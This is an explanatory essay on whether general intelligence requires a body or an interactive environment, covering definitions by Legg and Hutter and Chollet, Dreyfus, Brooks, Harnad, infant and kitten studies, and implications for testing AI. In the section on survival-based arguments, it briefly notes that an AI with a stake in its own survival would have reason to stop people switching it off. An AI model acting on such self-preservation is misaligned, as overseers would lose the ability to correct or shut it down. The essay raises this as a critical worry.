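# Does general intelligence require a body or an interactive environment, and what does this mean for testing AI?

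## What do "general intelligence", "embodiment" and "interactive environment" mean?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Philosophers have long debated whether it depends on having a body, and psychologists and AI researchers debate it today. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces the question back to Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image, and contrasts him with Descartes, who held that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses. Some people who build and study AI hold that a mind without a physical body would lack something essential. Others think an agent needs only an environment in which its actions have consequences, and that a computer can supply one. Still others expect learning from text to provide most of what general intelligence requires.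 The answer affects how people should test AI systems and what the scores mean.

A written test is a fixed set of questions that a model answers once each, with no chance to act and see what happens. For example, a test might ask how to load a dishwasher. The model can answer that plates face the spray arm, glasses go in the top rack, and nothing should stick out far enough to block the rotor. An examiner then marks the answer.

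Now suppose the spray arm has cracked and the model has to order a new one on a computer. It searches for the part, finds two that look alike, and puts one in the basket. The page lists a different machine, so the model goes back to check the manual. This test is interactive because what the model sees at each step depends on what it did at the step before.

Loading the machine is an embodied test, meaning an interactive test in which the agent controls a real or simulated body. The written description leaves out most of the difficulty. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a robot company's account of its own system, lists some of it: the robot has to separate stacked plates, turn a glass over or pass it from one arm to the other, keep hold of slippery things, and place items in the rack with an error of centimetres at most. Every load is different, and the robot has to recover when it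 fumbles. The Decoder reported that a later Figure system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute demonstration with 61 consecutive actions, though Figure gave no error rates. The three versions shouldn't be ranked from easy to hard, because many people who load a dishwasher every night would order the wrong spray arm.

### Agents, environments and bodies

Ordering the part and loading the machine both involve a loop in which a system observes, acts, and observes again, and the new observation reflects what the action did. An *agent* is any system that works this way. Its *environment* is whatever it observes and changes by acting, such as a room, a simulated kitchen, a game, or a computer's file system. *Feedback* is any information the agent gets back about whether its action worked, such as a number or the sight of a plate sliding off the rack.

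The interaction between an agent and its environment can be very simple. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, a player who watches the results will eventually work that out and change the guess. The guesses affect only the payout, not how the coins land, but the player still has something to learn.

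*Embodiment* means having a body with sensors and effectors (eyes and hands, cameras and grippers) located in a physical space. A simulated body has simulated sensors and effectors in a space that a program computes. For example, a simulated gripper can drop a simulated plate, and the program works out where the pieces go. A purely digital agent has neither kind of body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes such an agent as operating on data, receiving input signals and producing outputs that influence its later inputs. The paper does not count the computer running the agent as the agent's body, because the program would behave the same on different hardware.

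The term "embodiment" is used inconsistently for simulated bodies. Ma and Narayanan define it as spatial presence in the physical world, but elsewhere in the same paper they write of embodiment "both virtual and physical". The strict definition groups a simulated robot arm with a web browser, while the looser one groups it with a real arm. Either usage is acceptable, but an argument that switches between them can seem to prove more than it does, so simulated bodies need to be labeled as simulated throughout.

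*Grounding* is the connection between symbols, such as words, and the things they stand for. People often equate it with embodiment, largely because of where the problem came from. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in an AI system come to mean anything, and he and others answered that they need a sensory connection to the world, so "red" has to connect to seeing red. Ma and Narayanan require only that a symbol have a consistent, causal tie to something outside the system of symbols. By that standard, an agent that has tried and failed to buy a spray arm might have grounding for "out of stock" without ever having touched anything, though Harnad's requirement would rule this out. If Ma and Narayanan are right, a body is one source of grounding among several.

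Most AI systems now under test are *language models*. A developer starts with a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, and trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each guess, the training adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Developers then train the model further by trial and error. People or automatic checks score its attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Current models also take images as input.

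To open a file or click a button, a model needs a *harness*, the software around it that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the result as new input. Ma and Narayanan describe a thought experiment in which an agent on a server edits files as a form of memory and writes code to make its own tools. This fits a language model in a good harness. The arrangement is much the same when the model controls a robot. A score on an interactive test therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

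### Two definitions of intelligence

There is no agreed definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007) collected about seventy in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Chen (2026) reviewed six leading definitions in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still found no consensus, and proposed another. Two definitions have most influenced arguments about testing AI.

The first is Legg and Hutter's own. Having read the seventy, they concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they turned this into a formula:

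$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, is a similar rule for the agent's next observation and reward. $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect on average in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of its expected rewards over every environment in $E$, each multiplied by $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

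Because $E$ is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, by which someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10 next, even though a polynomial that fits those four numbers perfectly continues with 58. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so perfect performance in an environment that takes 15 bits to specify adds about as much to the total as an expected reward of 0.001 in one that takes 5. The chess computer Deep Blue therefore gets a very low score, because it plays one fairly complex game superbly and can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation.

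The definition is elegant, but it cannot be computed because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward". Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, also concede that the ranking of two agents can change with the choice of the reference computer that runs the programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A realistic kitchen or online shop would also presumably take a very long program to specify, so success in either would add almost nothing to the sum.

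The definition requires interaction, because $V$ has no value without an environment for the agent to act in. It does not require a body. The agent's sensors and effectors enter only as channels that carry signals, so a keyboard would be enough. The definition also allows written tests. A quiz is a very restricted environment in which the question is the observation, the answer is the action and the mark is the reward. Legg and Hutter complained in 2006 that ordinary intelligence tests pose one-off problems, which makes it hard to see how quickly a person picks up a new skill.

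*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far a program that copes with the test must differ from the simplest program that would have scored perfectly during practice. It runs from zero, where the practice solution also works on the test, towards one, where it is no help. If two robots with similar built-in knowledge learn to load a dishwasher equally well, one after ten practice loads and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

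The proviso matters because developers can make a system more skilled by training it on more data. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes a test in which Figure's robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in thirty homes it had never entered. It completed 56% of whole tasks, against 9% for a comparable model that Figure had not first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour. This is a big gain in skill, but whether it is also a gain in intelligence, in Chollet's sense, depends on how much the dataset had already taught the robot about such chores.

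Chollet also rejects the idea of one universal scale. He thinks human intelligence is broad but specialised, much as a fit human body can climb Everest and play basketball but would be useless on Venus. He therefore wants tests to stick to tasks people can recognise. He has little interest in the body itself. He writes that the reflexes that help infants take control of their limbs are too specific to matter unless someone is trying to build an artificial human body. The puzzles he designed to go with the definition were a written test, but their latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. Some readers find the definition too narrow. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet would not necessarily object, since he offers his definition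 as a useful one, not the only true one.

The working definition at the start of this section takes its breadth from Legg and Hutter and its emphasis on the unfamiliar from Chollet. It leaves open whether "a wide range of tasks" must include physical ones, and definitions of artificial general intelligence differ on this.

### Having, acquiring and demonstrating intelligence

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean that having a body is part of *having* intelligence, so that anything that lost its body would lose its intelligence too. It can also mean that nothing *acquires* intelligence without a body, or only that nothing can *demonstrate* its intelligence to others without one. "Intelligence needs an environment" can mean the same three things about an environment.

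People often confuse claims about how an ability is acquired with claims about what having it involves, and the literature on embodied cognition, the research programme that emphasises the body's role in thought, does not always help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* introduces the field through the environment's part in how cognitive abilities develop, which concerns acquiring them. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, instead address what having an ability involves, defining a "strongly embodied" ability as one that parts of the body outside the brain help to constitute. They explain the difference using a car. A motor is part of what makes something a car, whereas fuel is only something it needs to run, since a car with an empty tank is still a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, one standing criticism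 of the field is that it treats the body as part of cognition when the evidence shows only that cognition needs the body to work.

A body might be necessary for acquiring intelligence but not for having it. Chalmers points out that a being could lose its senses and still think thoughts it had acquired through them. He thinks a human born without any working senses, including bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. He nonetheless argues that a thinker that had never sensed anything is possible in principle. These claims are consistent because other possible minds need not develop the way human minds do.

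A person can also need an external object to retain knowledge that they acquired without it. Newen and Gallagher retell the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember where the Museum of Modern Art is. Otto may have first learned the address from a friend, without using the notebook, but he no longer knows it without the notebook. Philosophers dispute whether the notebook is literally part of his memory, but those who think it is are making a claim about having knowledge, not about acquiring it.

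Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no goal, or no desire to affect its environment, could still be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would be unobservable. For example, a chess grandmaster who refuses to move still knows how to play, but an observer couldn't tell that from watching.

Any test, including an embodied one, shows only what an agent does. Inferring what abilities it has, or how it acquired them, takes further argument. For example, a robot that drops a plate while putting it in a rack may have misjudged where the rack was, or its fingers may grip poorly.

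Claims that acquiring intelligence requires a body also have to specify whose body they mean. Chollet draws on the theory that infants are born with expectations that evolution encoded in their DNA, such as that objects do not pop in and out of existence. A language model learns from sentences written by people with bodies, and Chalmers thinks this gives its words a causal connection to the world through the people who use them. Neither the infant's expectations nor the model's connection to the world came through its own senses. Someone who says that acquiring intelligence requires a body might accept such inherited or borrowed experience, or might insist that the learner touch and drop things itself. Only the second version rules out a system that learns from text alone.

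## Why have people argued that intelligence needs a body?

The classic arguments for a body began as criticisms of one kind of AI. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers wrote programs that stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. These programs could prove theorems but did badly at things a dog does easily, such as recognising its owner or crossing a cluttered room. Several critics concluded that the programs failed at these tasks because they had no body. Today's AI mostly doesn't run on handwritten rules, so the criticism may not apply to it if the real problem was the rules rather than the lack of a body.

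### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), began with how people recognise things. Someone who notices a hazy film on an apple will see dust if they think the apple is wax, and moisture if they think it is fresh. Similarly, people hear the same sound as a different vowel or consonant depending on the meaning they expect. Programs of the time instead started with separate features, which they measured and added up. Dreyfus quotes the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who said that speech recognisers could handle somewhere between 20 and 100 distinct sound patterns, but that beyond that the patterns crowded together and the method stopped working.

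Dreyfus, following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that these expectations belong to the body. To feel silk, a person has to move a hand in a certain way and be ready for a certain sensation. A learner driver follows rules slowly and consciously, and then at some point stops. Dreyfus denied that the rules had merely become unconscious. He thought the body had picked up a way of coping that was never a set of rules, and that carries over from one sense or limb to another, so that someone can recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or just a look. His argument runs roughly as follows:

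1. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns and situations.
2. People do this by bodily skill, which explicit rules cannot capture.
3. A digital computer can only apply explicit rules to definite data.
4. So a digital computer cannot match human intelligence, even if engineers put it on wheels and give it arms.

This is mainly a claim about having intelligence, since bodily skill is supposed to be part of intelligent behaviour. It is not a recommendation to build robots, because Dreyfus thought a computer attached to a mechanical arm would still lack a body in the relevant sense. He assumed, though, that someone could in principle build an artificial agent with a real body out of parts sufficiently like ours. A summary of *Mind Over Machine*, his 1986 book with his brother, adds that human-like intelligence would also require a society more or less like ours. That may be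 true, but a system could learn a wide range of unfamiliar tasks without being much like a person.

AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's criticism. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the idea that a computer-controlled arm could never move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus doubted that it could because points close together in space can require very different arm positions, as with reaching one's ear and one's back, and the program had to finish its calculations before the ball arrived. He also repeated a rumour that MIT had built an elaborate arm by 1965 that nobody had yet programmed to move at all.

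A better reply came decades later, from neural networks. Dreyfus wrote that no one knew how to begin building a machine that could type from dictation, which phones now do. Phones are digital computers, but nobody wrote their rules for telling words apart. Instead, training adjusts a network's numbers until it uses the surrounding words to identify each sound, much as Dreyfus described. He was right about handwritten rules, but phones recognise speech without a body, so at least one of the abilities he tied to the body can exist without it. He could answer that taking dictation is a long way from understanding speech, but recognising speech was his most striking example.

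Dreyfus's account of how skills begin also suits computers better than he expected. He says a baby waves an arm at random, happens to touch something, and repeats the movement, guided only by the principle "Do that again." Developers now train language models and robots by similar trial and error.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also rejected the old programs, but he responded by building robots. The standard design at the time used sensor readings to build a central model of the room, planned a route through the model, and sent the plan to the motors. If someone moved a chair, the model was wrong. Brooks said that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot should look at the room again instead of relying on a stored model.

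Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described a control system made of parts that each connect sensing to action directly. He built it in layers, from the bottom up:

1. The lowest layer avoids objects. When a sensor detects something close, the layer turns the robot away. The builders test and debug it until the robot can look after itself.
2. The next layer makes the robot wander. The object-avoiding layer keeps running underneath, so the robot wanders without hitting things.
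3. A third layer explores, by picking somewhere to go. While it has a destination, it overrides the aimless headings of the wandering layer. When it has none, the robot goes back to wandering.

Each layer consists of small *finite-state machines*, simple devices that are in one of a few states and change state when a signal arrives. They all run at once, without a central controller. A higher layer can take control from a lower one by replacing signals going into its machines (*suppression*) or blocking signals coming out of them (*inhibition*). Brooks reported that robots of this kind ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. One, called Herbert, collected soda cans.

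Brooks drew on these small robots to argue that behaviour is intelligent because of how a creature interacts with the world, not because of a store of symbols inside it. He also noted that evolution produced perception and movement first, and that human-like intelligence grew out of them. He concluded that AI should start with complete robots and work up. His argument combines a claim about what intelligence is with advice about how engineers could produce it. It offers little insight into how an agent acquires intelligence by learning, because people designed and debugged each layer of his robots.

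The evolutionary premise is weaker than it looks, because engineers needn't repeat evolution's order. Computers could do long division decades before they could recognise a cat. Looking at the world again also only helps with what is visible now. Someone ordering a spray arm for a dishwasher has to remember what the manual said yesterday and allow for a part that won't arrive until Thursday. Brooks's design had no large memory, and it struggled with detailed maps, complex sequences of actions and language. He did not rule out internal models altogether, and *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history with the same title as his paper, quotes his complaint that critics often thought he had. His modules did make small built-in assumptions about their surroundings, but remembering a manual requires much more than that. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted the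 goal of studying complete agents in real environments but denied that the environments had to be physical, arguing that an operating system would do.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad's (1990) objection to the old programs was about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of meaningless marks with another, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Codebreakers do sometimes decipher a dead language in a similar way, but they can draw on a living language they already speak and on their knowledge of the world.

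Harnad's solution has three stages. First, when a person looks at a horse, the senses produce an inner copy of the shape it casts on the retina, which is enough to tell one horse from another. A second process keeps only the features of that copy that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to do this. Third, the word "horse" becomes a name for whatever has those features. Once people have learned some words this way, they can learn many others from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is by being told that it looks like a horse with stripes.

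Harnad argues that symbols connected only to other symbols mean nothing to the system that uses them, and that thinking requires symbols that mean something to the thinker. He concludes that a thinking system must have some symbols connected to the world through its senses. This is a claim about what a system needs to have intelligence. He expected people to learn most of their categories from experience, but allowed that some might be innate.

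Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't require much of a body. Only the most basic words need to be connected to the things they refer to, and a fixed camera could connect the word "horse" to horses. As the previous section explained, Ma and Narayanan would also accept causal connections that aren't sensory.

Meaning is also different from ability. Harnad builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines following rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that his written replies pass for a native speaker's. He concludes that a computer doing the same would not understand Chinese either. But the thought experiment assumes that the replies are perfect. If a system could give such replies without understanding anything, its lack of understanding need not make it fail at any written task. General intelligence, defined as the ability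 to learn and carry out tasks, might therefore not need meaning in Harnad's sense. Harnad did suspect that symbolic programs had achieved so little because they lacked grounding. That is a claim about ability, and experiments on language models that learn only from text can test it.

### What babies learn by moving

Psychologists who study infants make a different argument, about how agents acquire intelligence. Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), argue that intelligence emerges as an agent senses, moves and interacts with its environment. They advise AI researchers to start with something like a baby, which uses several senses at once, develops in stages, explores without a goal, and has adults around to help.

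One of their examples involves a toy inside a transparent box with an opening on one side. Nine-month-olds are worse at getting the toy out of this box than out of an opaque one, because they reach straight for it and hit the plastic. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home, with no instructions to the parents. A month later, the babies who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in a transparent box, and the others did not. The first group had learned to recognise transparent surfaces as solid by touching them.

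Another example is a mistake that babies make at around eight to ten months. An experimenter hides a toy in one place several times, then hides it somewhere else while the baby watches. After a short delay, the baby reaches for the toy in the old place. Babies stop doing this when they start to move around by themselves. When researchers put babies who couldn't yet crawl into wheeled walkers, which let them move around three or four months early, the babies began to search in the right place sooner.

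Smith and Gasser infer from such findings that acting in a physical world is crucial to the flexible intelligence people develop, and so to building machines that have it. The findings are good evidence that babies learn by acting, but weaker evidence that a body is necessary. Both groups in the bucket experiment had bodies, but their hands got different feedback. The walkers helped babies learn sooner, but babies without walkers eventually learned the same things. Smith and Gasser themselves mention that blind children develop comparable spatial concepts using their other senses. And even if human babies could learn that clear plastic is solid only by acting, a machine might be able to learn it another way.

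In another experiment they describe, a ribbon ties a three-month-old baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot. Within minutes the baby works out that kicking makes the mobile jiggle, and kicks more. Some babies get angry when kicking no longer moves the mobile. The baby needs a leg to kick with, but it discovers that its own actions change what it sees, which could also be true of an agent with no legs.

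### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether movement matters for learning by letting one kitten in each pair walk while the other was carried past much the same sights. They reared the kittens in the dark, apart from three-hour daily sessions in a lit carousel. There, a mechanism connected the walking kitten to the other's carrier, so that the carrier moved as the first kitten walked.

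The best-known test that followed used a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to develop normal visually guided behaviour.

A 1970 follow-up by Hein and others tested whether the passive kittens could see the drop but were just timid or sluggish. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It later passed the tests with the eye it had used for walking and failed them with the other, which is hard to explain by timidity. But the 1970 experiments also found that kittens that first rode passively could still learn to stretch out a limb towards an approaching surface once the experimenters let them walk, although it took them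 longer.

Other researchers had trouble replicating the original result, and some doubted that walking was the main factor. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had been paying less attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. These kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, although they had not walked. Calling a kitten "passive" is also imprecise if it can look around. Hein later investigated whether all visually guided movement depends on eye movements.

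Later studies also challenged Held's related work on people. He had found that volunteers wearing prism goggles, which shifted everything they saw to one side, adapted if they walked about but not if someone pushed them in a wheelchair. Other laboratories then found some adaptation even when people made no movements of their own. By the late 1970s, the usual view was that moving oneself helps adaptation but isn't essential.

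*Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), a call for AI with a body, cites the kitten carousel as showing that embodied interaction is vital to cognitive abilities, but does not mention the attention experiment. The original result concerned whether kittens could use vision to guide movement, which is much narrower than intelligence. Both kittens also had a body, but the passive one lacked control over what it saw.

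### Having something to lose

Paolo and colleagues also give an argument based on survival. Living things maintain *homeostasis*, which means they keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range they need to stay alive. A thirsty animal therefore has a reason of its own to find out where the water is. The argument goes:

1. General intelligence requires caring about what is true and what is worth doing.
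2. Things matter only to a system that can perish and has to act to keep itself going.
3. Being such a system requires a body.
4. So general intelligence requires a body.

Paolo and colleagues think language models make things up because they don't care about the truth. They propose agents that value their own continued existence and so learn to value truth as well. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) makes a similar idea part of its definition of embodiment, in which a self-maintaining system depends on its environment and the environment therefore matters to it.

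Accurate beliefs don't always help an animal survive, though. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is wrong about foxes nearly every time and may live longer because of it. Nor is it clear that an agent needs anything at stake to pursue a goal well. Deep Blue played chess well without caring whether it won. A defender of the view that stakes are necessary can say that chess is too narrow, and that an agent in an open world has to decide for itself what deserves its attention. But people often do this when they have nothing at stake themselves. Someone ordering a spray arm for a neighbour's dishwasher still ignores the adverts. The defender could reply that only a creature with needs of its own could have learned to do that. Then the argument is about acquiring intelligence after all, and the defender would have to show that systems without needs can't learn the same thing.

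It is also doubtful that only something with a body can perish. Paolo and colleagues count a network router that learns from its traffic as embodied, and they think the systems that recommend posts on social media come closer to embodiment than language models do, partly because those systems survive only if they meet their goals. Neither the router nor the recommendation systems have a body in the ordinary sense. Another worry is practical: an AI with a stake in its own survival would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* itself warns that recreating an organism's condition in a machine may not be controllable.

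### Feasible routes and ripe bananas

Language models made the question urgent again by doing well on many written tests. In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) concede that many abilities don't need a body, but argue that general intelligence as a whole does.

One of their arguments is that a general-purpose intelligence should be able to run a general-purpose robot, and that even an abstract plan has to account for the body that will carry it out. A route isn't feasible if the ceiling is too low or the floor can't take the weight. To the objection that this is just robotics, they answer that the same logic would let someone strip out vision and language too, until only abstract reasoning remained. That is a fair point about where to draw the line. But a planner can know about low ceilings without having bumped into one, just as an architect can design doorways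 for wheelchairs without having used a wheelchair. The premise that plans must respect physical limits therefore supports the claim that a planner needs knowledge about bodies. It would take a further argument to show that the planner must have a body.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that language leaves too much out. "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if someone has cooked it, nobody present is allergic and no religious rule forbids it, among other conditions. A person asked whether a banana is ripe enough to eat can describe its colour, but any explanation eventually rests on people having eaten similar bananas without harm. They conclude that this knowledge is rooted in embodiment. That is true, but the experience can be other people's, as most of what anyone knows about poisonous mushrooms comes from others having eaten them. Such borrowed experience may be enough for having intelligence,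 but whether it is enough for acquiring intelligence depends on how much of it words can convey.

Their definition of embodiment allows a virtual environment, but they say most discerning researchers won't be convinced until an AI has controlled a robot successfully in the real world for a long time. This is a claim about demonstrating intelligence, and partly a prediction about researchers. Even if they are right, a system could have general intelligence before then.

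### Every agreed example has a body

The shortest argument that intelligence needs a body is that the only intelligent agents everyone agrees on have one. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make this point in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They add that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own, and they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. The report doesn't clearly separate having intelligence from acquiring it. It suggests that experience lets an agent build an understanding of its environment, which is about acquiring intelligence, but it also says that embodiment may turn "simulated" general intelligence into "actual" general intelligence, which sounds more like a claim about having it.

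Every intelligent animal we know of has a body, but this doesn't show that intelligence needs one, because these animals share many other traits. They are all made of cells, for example, and descend from the same ancestor. In 1940, every competent chess player was a living human, but computers now play chess well too. The octopus isn't independent evidence that intelligence needs a body, even though its intelligence evolved largely separately from ours, because our last common ancestor already had a body.

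Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, makes the problem clearer. Let $N$ be the claim that general intelligence needs a body, and $E$ the observation that every agreed example has one. Then

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(\text{not } N \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid \text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)}$$

If $N$ is true, $E$ is certain. But $E$ is also very likely if $N$ is false, because until recently evolution was the only process that produced intelligence, and it only produces organisms. If $E$ has a 90% chance when $N$ is false, someone who initially gave $N$ a 50% chance should raise that to about 53%.

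The observation would be stronger evidence if people had built many capable systems without bodies and all of them had clearly fallen short. Those failures would then be the evidence, and the octopus would add little. The word "agreed" is also a problem, because a language model isn't an agreed example as long as people dispute whether it has general intelligence, however much it can do. So $E$ could remain true for years after someone had built a generally intelligent system without a body.

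Fellous and colleagues accept that language models may already show simulated general intelligence. A simulated storm doesn't produce rain, but a simulated calculator does produce correct answers. If general intelligence is an ability to learn and carry out tasks, simulating it seems to be enough, as with the calculator, at least for tasks on a computer. Someone who disagrees needs to explain what the simulation lacks without simply answering "a body".

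Their definition of embodiment makes the inference even harder to use. It covers both physical and simulated systems that sense and act on their surroundings and keep an identity over time. Yet none of the agreed examples has a simulated body, so if they show that a body is necessary, they equally show that it must be physical. If a simulated body is enough, then a computer can provide whatever the body contributes.

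## Can a digital environment do what a body is said to do?

Ma and Narayanan think an agent can do without a body altogether, even a simulated one. A body brings grounding with it, and in their view grounding is what intelligence needs, so any other source of grounding would do as well. They start from five published definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and extract four properties that together would satisfy all five:

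1. Motivation. The agent has to rank some states above others and move towards the better ones. A pure predictor of text has no such ranking, because it only knows which symbols tend to go together. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, but people's ratings of the agent's answers could supply it.
2. Prediction. Language models predict text extremely well after training on text, so this property needs neither a body nor grounding.
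3. Understanding of causality. The agent learns what its actions change by acting and watching the result. The environment needs consistent rules, but it doesn't have to be physical.
4. Learning from experience. The agent needs a way to tell good results from bad ones and a method for getting more of the good ones. Programs have reached superhuman levels at chess and Go by trial and error.

Paolo and colleagues would object that only a living thing has real motivation. Ma and Narayanan answer that staying alive is just a difficult, long-term goal in a changing environment. They think a hard enough goal in a complex enough digital environment would require the same abilities.

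Their example is a language model on a server, whose human partner tells it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, and writes small programs that it charges people to use. It tracks which of these pays best and does more of it. The human transfers the money, proves their identity to websites and gets past the checks that keep bots out.

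The argument needs the example of the money-making agent because showing that each property is possible without a body doesn't show that all four are possible together without one. Similarly, a traveller who doesn't book early can find a cheap hotel, and can find a hotel in Venice in August, but may not find a cheap hotel in Venice in August. If the money-making agent is possible, it has all four properties at once.

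### Does the definition decide the answer?

Describing one possible agent that is intelligent and has no body is enough to show that intelligence doesn't need one. A long list of required properties makes such an agent harder to describe, so Ma and Narayanan don't weaken this argument by including unnecessary properties. But a long list is a problem for their other conclusion, that intelligence needs grounding, because some of the properties that need grounding might not be necessary for intelligence. They reply that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions and that everything else on the list needs grounding. This reply works only if no property missing from the list could, without grounding, combine with prediction to produce intelligence. Their conclusion about the body is better supported than their conclusion about grounding.

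The answer still depends on what counts as intelligence. Fellous and colleagues describe intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Organisms have bodies, so this description comes close to assuming that intelligence requires one. Ma and Narayanan's account favours the opposite answer. They classify emotion, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as human traits, and they say that an uncaring program that only follows orders could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, list embodiment among the ingredients of humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, but don't tie intelligence in general to a particular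 kind of body. Their view is therefore compatible with Ma and Narayanan's conclusion about the body.

Definitions of embodiment can settle the matter just as easily. Brock (2024) argues in *Intelligence as Computation* that nothing can be disembodied, because even a calculation on a chip physically changes its circuits. Ma and Narayanan don't count the hardware as part of the agent, since a program gives the same result on any computer, but this ignores timing. A slow computer will calculate the same swing of a table-tennis bat as a fast one, but too late to hit the ball. Still, if everything that computes has a body, then a web server has one, and the claim that intelligence needs a body no longer rules anything out.

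*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) gives a subtler definition, in which an agent is embodied if its sensors, effectors and decision-making are part of the environment, so that events there can change them. By this definition, even ordinary simulated agents that learn by trial and error are formally embodied to some degree. The money-making agent might be too, since it keeps its memory in files that it or anyone else on the server could edit.

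*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) fairly summarizes the evidence about bodies in the ordinary sense of the word: good evidence supports the idea that human concepts are rooted in sensing and moving, but it doesn't establish that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence.

### Borrowed hands and borrowed goals

The money-making agent gets a lot of help from a human. Ma and Narayanan stipulate that the human follows direct instructions and contributes no ideas. Some of this help has little to do with intelligence. For example, websites block bots on purpose, and asking a friend to make a payment because your bank has frozen your account doesn't make you less intelligent.

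But the stipulation is hard to keep to. If the agent starts reselling dishwasher parts and asks the human whether a returned spray arm is cracked, the human is doing the inspection, which is much of the job. Even "post this parcel" leaves the human to find a box, some tape and the post office. Anyone who follows instructions has to fill in missing steps, and those steps can take a lot of skill that is easy to overlook in a thought experiment.

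Ma and Narayanan claim that the agent, if implemented optimally, could complete arbitrarily complex tasks about as well as the human could. This is plausible for fixing code, where the human contributes almost nothing. But when a task ends with a physical delivery, the agent and the human do it together. A stricter version of the example would let the human do only what a website requires a person to do, such as showing a passport, and count every other request as help.

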